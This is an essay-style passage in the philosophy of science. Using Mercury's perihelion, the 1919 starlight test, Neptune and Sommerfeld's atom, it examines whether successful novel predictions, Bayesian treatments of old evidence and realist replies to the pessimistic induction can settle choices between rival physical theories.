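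The impasse is real for the serious cases, however. Bohmian mechanics adds particle positions to the wave function, which makes it less economical than many-worlds, but it has only one outcome for each measurement and a more familiar role for probability. Someone who favours many-worlds because it posits less must explain why economy matters more than these advantages. *The Devil Made Me Write This Post* recommends remaining undecided, as a detective should for the rest of her life if she has three equally likely suspects and loses them and all the evidence in a fire.

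Tulodziecki still counts a virtue such as simplicity as epistemic, and not merely convenient, when it helps scientists achieve their current aims in seeking knowledge, even if it is not a sign of truth. The simplicity of general relativity could then be a good scientific reason to develop that theory rather than its teleparallel equivalent, without being a reason to believe that spacetime is curved.

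## When may a scientific realist treat new predictions as settling the choice?

Observation can favour Newton's theory or Einstein's because they predict different results, but it cannot favour general relativity over its teleparallel equivalent, because those two predict the same results. Realists often give special weight to predictions that are new in some sense. They argue that a theory may fit the known facts only because someone built it to fit them, but that a long run of successful new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), this version of the argument is known as the "ultimate argument" for realism. Realists who use it have to define "new" and account for the fact that Newton's theory successfully predicted a planet but still turned out to be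 false.

### Three kinds of novelty

A result is new in time if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. The philosopher Karl Popper had this kind of novelty in mind when he praised the eclipse test of 1919, which came four years after Einstein's prediction.

A prediction is use-novel if a theory entails it without anyone having adjusted the theory to fit it, even if the result was already known. Elie Zahar and John Worrall developed this idea in the 1970s, and Zahar's main example was Mercury's perihelion. In 1974, Alan Musgrave proposed another kind of novelty, in which a prediction is new if the best rival theory does not also make it.

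| Kind of novelty | Mercury's perihelion | Bending of starlight |
|---|---|---|
| New in time | No, Le Verrier reported it in 1859 | Yes |
| Not used in building the theory | Disputed | Yes |
| Not expected on the rival | Yes, unless someone repairs Newton's theory | Yes for the amount, though Newton's theory can give half of it |

The dispute about Mercury concerns what Einstein did between 1913 and 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe about fifty pages of calculations that Einstein made with his friend Michele Besso, mostly in June 1913, using an early version of general relativity called the *Entwurf* (draft) theory. Einstein and Besso first got 1,821 arcseconds per century, because they had made the Sun ten times too massive and the formula contains the square of its mass. The correct figure for the draft theory is 18 arcseconds,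 five-twelfths of what general relativity predicts. Einstein kept quiet about the shortfall and worked on the theory for two more years. When he finally abandoned it, he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the 18 arcseconds were one of his reasons.

Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, takes that letter to show that Mercury influenced Einstein's choice of equations, so the advance of its perihelion isn't novel even in Zahar's sense. This inference seems too quick. Einstein rejected one theory partly because it gave 18 arcseconds per century, but he did not adjust general relativity to give 43, and it contains nothing he could have adjusted.

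Selection is still a legitimate worry, since someone who tries enough theories will eventually find one that fits. If a new theory's prediction were equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and +100 arcseconds, it would have a one in twenty chance of falling within the range known in 1915, 45 ± 5. Someone who tried three such theories would have about a one in seven chance of finding at least one that fit. But the uncertainty is now more than 5,000 times smaller, and general relativity's prediction still agrees with the measurement. Einstein could not have selected a theory to match digits that nobody had measured, so a more precise measurement of an old effect is partly a new test.

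### How physicists weighed the two results

If physicists gave extra weight to results predicted in advance, they should have treated the bending of starlight as stronger evidence than Mercury's orbit. Brush checked this against their publications. In the first two or three years after the eclipse, most of those who commented treated the two results as equally strong evidence. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who said explicitly that the bending of starlight counted for more because Einstein had predicted it in advance.

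The experts preferred Mercury partly because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation depends on a deeper part of the theory. Brush thinks another reason mattered most, though physicists seldom stated it. Astronomers had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's motion by other means and had failed, so a better explanation was unlikely to turn up. Nobody had yet made a comparable effort with starlight. Some critics suggested, for example, that an extended solar atmosphere refracted the light, and it took time to establish that an atmosphere dense enough to do this would also slow down passing comets. About ten years passed after the eclipse before the astronomer Robert Trumpler could plausibly say that no other theory accounted for the measurements.

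American astronomers gave the bending of starlight more weight, mainly because their own observations of the 1922 eclipse had confirmed the prediction. Brush concludes that the main benefit of predicting a result in advance is publicity, which in this case forced physicists to consider general relativity when many of them would otherwise have ignored it.

Brush admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because the two results differ in accuracy and importance as well as in timing. Also, what persuaded physicists doesn't establish what should have persuaded them. But the history of quantum mechanics supports the same conclusion. According to *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* (Brush 2010), experts in atomic physics accepted the theory by 1927, before anyone had confirmed a prediction it made in advance. They accepted it because it explained facts that the older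 quantum theory of Bohr and Sommerfeld could not. One member of the Swedish Academy, C. W. Oseen, thought this was not enough and held up the Nobel Prizes for Heisenberg and Schrödinger until 1932, when the discovery of the positron confirmed a prediction by Paul Dirac.

Use-novelty fits this history better than novelty in time. For instance, experimenters already knew the energy needed to remove an electron from helium, and the older theory could not reproduce the figure. In 1928 and 1929 Egil Hylleraas calculated it from Schrödinger's equation, which nobody had adjusted to fit helium.

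### The problem of old evidence

Old evidence causes trouble for anyone who measures support by probability. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E raises the probability of H. Bayes's theorem gives the new probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Astronomers already knew about the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion in 1915, so the probability of this evidence, P(E), was 1. P(E | H), its probability given general relativity, was then also 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to P(H | E) = P(H). The advance would therefore have given general relativity no support, though almost every physicist thought it gave a great deal.

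Clark Glymour suggested in 1980 that the support came from Einstein's discovery in November 1915 that his theory entails Mercury's advance. Daniel Garber developed this idea by giving the statement "the theory entails the evidence" a probability below 1 until someone does the calculation. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a more general version in 2015, in which scientists learn that the theory explains the evidence satisfactorily.

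Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, objects that these proposals identify the wrong evidence. Whether one statement entails another is a question of logic, and it would be bizarre if a fact of logic, rather than a planet's motion, supported a theory of gravity. Einstein's calculation certainly increased his confidence in general relativity, but a cause of confidence need not be evidence, since a drug could also make someone more confident in the theory.

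Howson's own answer is to treat probabilities as relations between statements, not as a record of what someone believes on a certain date. One compares the probability of Mercury's advance given general relativity with its probability given classical theory, in both cases assuming the rest of what physicists knew but not the advance itself. The first probability is close to 1 and the second is tiny, so the Bayes factor is very large. Jefferys and Berger's calculation works the same way and doesn't use the date on which the advance was measured.

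This is the most convincing of the answers, but it requires deciding what else to leave out. Astronomers proposed Vulcan and Hall's exponent only because they knew about Mercury, so it isn't obvious whether those ideas belong to "the rest of what physicists knew". Howson's answer also needs a prior probability for general relativity, and he uses the theory's simplicity and unity to argue that this probability was not negligible. The Bayes factor is then so large that the exact prior hardly matters.

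### Why fitting the same data doesn't mean equal support

Worrall's account of prediction and accommodation explains why theories that fit the same data can differ in support. Accommodation means fitting a theory to a known result by adjusting its parameters or auxiliary assumptions. Worrall divides a theory into a core and the parameters that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, is that light is a wave, which leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the spacing of the fringes the light produces after passing through two slits. The completed theory then fits the fringes perfectly, but the fringes support it only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation.

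Once the fringes have fixed the wavelength, the theory predicts the pattern that the same light will make through a single slit. Nobody adjusted the theory to fit that pattern, so a match supports the core as well. A core can also entail a result without using any parameters. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, which follows from Copernicus's idea that the Earth is a planet that overtakes others. Ptolemy had to add an extra circle for each planet and adjust it to produce the same effect.

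Hall's law of gravity and general relativity both fit Mercury's orbit, including the advance of its perihelion that Newton's law leaves unexplained. Hall chose his exponent to match this advance, so the advance supports that exponent only for someone who already believes that gravity follows a simple power law with an unknown exponent. To predict the advance, general relativity needs the Sun's mass, the speed of light, and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers and physicists can measure all of these without using the advance, so the advance supports the core of general relativity.

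In his mature view, Worrall asks whether constructing the theory required the result, whatever its inventor had in mind. Einstein's letter to Sommerfeld is much less important on this test. One can derive Einstein's equations, apart from the cosmological constant, without using Mercury's orbit, by requiring that they hold in all coordinate systems, contain no derivatives of the metric higher than the second, conserve energy and momentum, and agree with Newton's equation in weak fields.

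Newton might have agreed. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) argues that he wanted phenomena to match a theory's predictions and also to provide accurate measurements of its parameters, and that physicists were right by this standard to replace his theory with Einstein's.

### The case against giving prediction any special weight

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes explained why they seem impressive. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it, and that reason makes the hypothesis more credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data does not make it more credible.

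Data can certainly support a hypothesis built to fit them. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates from a class's test scores that the average is, say, 1,100. The teacher built this hypothesis entirely from the scores, and the scores establish it beyond doubt.

Patrick Maher's coin example is the best-known argument on the other side. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the apparently random results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

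Marc Lange showed that the intuition changes if the results alternate between tails and heads. Most people then trust both forecasts about equally, because anyone can see the pattern. So the timing matters only when we can't see what connects the results, because a successful forecast is then a sign that something does. Peter Lipton defends prediction on similar grounds. People who already know the answer may distort a theory to reach it, so outsiders who can't easily detect the distortion have reason to trust a forecast more.

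Physicists can read Einstein's equations and check that they contain no parameter for Mercury, so they hardly need such signs. The history of the starlight test illustrates this. In August 1914 a German expedition went to Crimea to measure the deflection of starlight during an eclipse, but war broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Brush points out that accurate observations would have shown twice the deflection that Einstein predicted at the time. The correct value he derived in November 1915 would then have explained a known result instead of predicting a new one. The derivation would have been the same, so it is hard to believe that the deflection is better evidence for general relativity because the war prevented the earlier observations.

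Prediction can even have a disadvantage, because observers who know what a theory predicts may be biased towards finding it, as critics said of Eddington in 1919. Le Verrier's measurements could not have been biased in this way, because general relativity did not yet exist when he made them.

Whether a result came before or after the theory therefore does not matter in itself. Using the result to build the theory matters when it shows that the theory could have been adjusted to fit other results equally well, and a Bayes factor already accounts for this.

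### Newton's theory and the discovery of Neptune

Newton's theory made a successful prediction that was new in all three senses. By the 1840s Uranus was more than an arcminute from its calculated position. Le Verrier used the discrepancy to work out where an unseen planet would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place. Nobody had identified the planet before or used a sighting of it to adjust the theory. Some astronomers, including George Airy, had wondered whether the inverse-square law might fail so far from the Sun, but that idea gave no reason to expect a planet there.

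A realist in 1846 could have argued that the success of Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune would be a miracle if Newton's theory were not approximately true. Yet physicists no longer believe in a force that acts instantly through flat space. Timothy Lyons uses the case against realists because several other assumptions behind the prediction were also false. Le Verrier began from a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that Neptune does not fit. He placed Neptune at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, rather than the true 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. He still got its direction right because Uranus had overtaken Neptune in about 1822, and the change in Neptune's pull on Uranus around that time showed where Neptune must be.

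General relativity explains this success. At Uranus's distance from the Sun, GM/(rc²) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so relativity turns the planet's orbit by only about 0.002 arcseconds in each 84-year revolution, far too little to affect a discrepancy of more than an arcminute. Le Verrier would therefore have found the same planet with Einstein's equations.

The discovery of Neptune settled the choice between an unseen planet and a law of gravity that fails noticeably at the distance of Uranus, and nobody has had to reverse that choice. It did not show that gravity is a force, because the calculation would have worked just as well if gravity were curvature. It also did not show that Newton's law would be accurate enough for Mercury, where Le Verrier used the same method to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

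### The pessimistic induction

Larry Laudan made a general argument from such cases in 1981. The history of science contains many successful theories that scientists now consider false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Today's theories are successful too, so we should expect them to turn out false as well. Realists can exclude many of the past theories by counting only those that made successful new predictions, but Newton's theory made such predictions and is still a counterexample.

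Sommerfeld's model of the hydrogen atom also led to a successful new prediction from false assumptions. In 1915 and 1916 he let the electron move round the nucleus in ellipses, corrected its motion for special relativity, and predicted small splittings in the spectral lines, which Friedrich Paschen confirmed. But electrons do not follow such orbits, and Sommerfeld left out their spin, which nobody had yet proposed. Dirac's equation of 1928 includes spin and has no orbits, yet it gives exactly the same formula for the energy levels because Sommerfeld's two mistakes happen to cancel. This case is harder for realists than Neptune's discovery because the false orbits were essential to the derivation.

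Realists have three main replies. The simplest is that the old theory was approximately true within a domain. This works well for most of what Newton's theory implies about the planets. Positions, speeds and masses also appear in general relativity, and Newton's values for them are wrong by known and very small amounts. The reply fails for the gravitational force, because the claim that such a force exists can't be wrong by a small amount.

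The reply defends fewer classical claims in the case of quantum mechanics. Interpretations differ on how definite a golf ball's position is. The ball has an exact position in Bohmian mechanics, but only a nearly exact one within each branch in many-worlds. For the electron in a hydrogen atom, the classical description is not even approximately true.

A second reply is structural realism, which accepts only a theory's claims about relations. Worrall revived it in 1989 with an example from optics. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and derived equations for how much light a glass surface reflects. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but the same equations follow from Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field. Newton's law of gravity did not survive unchanged, but Einstein's equation approaches it when gravity is weak and speeds are low.

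Structural realism suits the quantum case better than the first reply does. Ehrenfest's equations have the same form as Newton's, with averages in place of definite values, and Sommerfeld's formula survived exactly although his orbits did not. But a structural realist in 1900 would also have believed that a system's present state determines its future, and that every body has a definite position and momentum at the same time. Both are claims about structure that are false in standard quantum mechanics. Picking out the structure that survived is easy once the new theory is available, and much harder beforehand. The mathematician Max Newman raised another difficulty in 1928. If a theory's only content is that *some* relations with a certain abstract pattern hold among things, almost any collection with enough members will make it true. A structural realist therefore has to say something about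 which relations are meant, and that brings back part of what the view was supposed to leave out.

The third reply is that the new theory explains the old one's success through the limit. This reply is the best supported of the three because one can calculate how large the old theory's errors are and where they start to matter, as with Uranus, without having to guess which parts of it were right. The reply also works fairly well in the quantum case. Ehrenfest's theorem and decoherence explain why classical predictions for golf balls succeed, although they do not explain why anyone sees a single outcome.

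The same reply also creates a problem for realists. If Newton's theory could succeed because it agrees with a better theory in a certain domain, general relativity may be succeeding for the same reason. Its success would then be no miracle, even if it is wrong about what gravity is. A realist can reasonably expect any better theory to reproduce general relativity's predictions wherever people have tested them, as general relativity reproduces Newton's in the domain where his theory works.

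### Theories nobody has thought of

P. Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives is the worry that scientists keep failing to think of equally well-supported theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the succession from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's.

For example, nobody in the 1920s had conceived of type II Newton-Cartan theory, which gives the same results as general relativity for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight.

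This problem affects Howson's calculation. To find how probable Mercury's advance would be if general relativity were false, Howson assumes that classical theory would then be true, because it was the only serious alternative at the time. Suppose instead that in 1915 someone gave Newton's theory a probability of 60 per cent, general relativity 10 per cent, and all the theories nobody had thought of 30 per cent. Mercury's orbit reduces the probability of Newton's theory almost to zero. The new probability of general relativity depends on how well the unconceived theories, taken together, would have predicted the orbit. It rises to 97 per cent if they gave the observed advance a probability of one in a hundred, but only to 40 per cent if they gave it one in two. Nobody can calculate which figure is right, because nobody knows what the unconceived theories are.

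Newton's theory loses in both versions of the example, so unconceived theories can weaken the case for believing the winning theory without making its rival preferable.

Philip Kitcher replies that a merely possible rival is no reason for doubt, and that scientists should wait until someone produces one. This is sensible advice for research but a weaker argument about belief, since type II theory fitted the classic tests just as well before anyone had written it down. Michael Devitt argues that scientists have become better at investigating what they cannot observe, so their past failures are a poor guide to the present. Better instruments rule out more theories, though they don't make anyone better at inventing them. Pulsars and satellite clocks, for example, already counted against type II theory by the time it appeared.

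Anjan Chakravartty replies that unconceived theories pose little threat to a realist who believes only the parts of a theory that its successors are likely to keep. This reply seems the most promising, provided the realist can say in advance which parts those are. The cases of Neptune and Sommerfeld's atom suggest a test. A claim is at risk if a theory that contradicts it could give the same results. We can identify some of these claims from known rival theories, and future rivals may reveal more.

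### When a choice is settled

These arguments support four conditions. New predictions, or old results that a theory did not need, settle a choice between theories when:

1. The choice is between stated rivals that predict measurably different results.
2. The results favour one rival by so much that no reasonable starting odds could reverse the verdict, and this rival did not need those results to fix its parameters. Known repairs to the others fail further tests.
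3. The verdict covers only the range of conditions and the precision of the tests, and within that range the winner also accounts for the loser's successes.
4. Belief extends only to those claims of the winning theory that every known theory able to pass the same tests shares.

The first condition is needed because a Bayes factor compares particular theories, and showing that one is better supported than another doesn't show how either compares with a third. The second allows for Worrall's distinction between conditional and unconditional support, and it requires a large Bayes factor so that simplicity, or any other source of prior odds, cannot decide the matter. Neptune and Vulcan show why the third is needed. The fourth follows from the pessimistic induction and the problem of unconceived alternatives. It also makes the verdict against Newton more secure than the verdict for Einstein, because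 no future theory can make Newton's prediction for Mercury correct, but one could show that some claim of Einstein's was less well supported than it seemed.

| | Newtonian gravity and general relativity | Classical and quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Newton's theory and its known repairs | Classical mechanics as a theory of all matter |
| Domain | The solar system, binary pulsars and merging black holes | Atoms, molecules and metal particles of up to about 172,000 daltons |
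| Settled claims | Clock rates depend on height and speed; changes in gravity take time to travel and carry energy | Atoms have discrete energy levels; matter interferes |
| Open claims | Whether gravity is curvature or torsion | Whether particles always have positions; whether every outcome occurs |

The choice between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity meets the first three conditions, and new evidence has settled more claims over time. In 1920 a realist had good reason to believe that clocks run slower near the Sun. Experiments on gravity had not yet shown that its effects take time to travel, because a theory with instantaneous gravity could have passed the same tests. The Hulse-Taylor pulsar and LIGO's detections have since settled that claim too. They have not settled whether spacetime is curved, because the teleparallel theory passes the same tests. A realist can believe that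 the metric has the values Einstein's equation gives it, to the precision of the tests, and suspend judgement about the rest. The choice is not settled for galaxies, where astronomers still have to choose between dark matter and a different law of gravity.

Classical mechanics fails as a theory of all matter because it cannot account for stable atoms or the interference of sodium particles. Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds can both account for these, but they differ on whether a particle always has a position, so the fourth condition leaves that question open. Whether quantum mechanics holds exactly for objects as large as a golf ball also remains open, since under collapse theories it does not.
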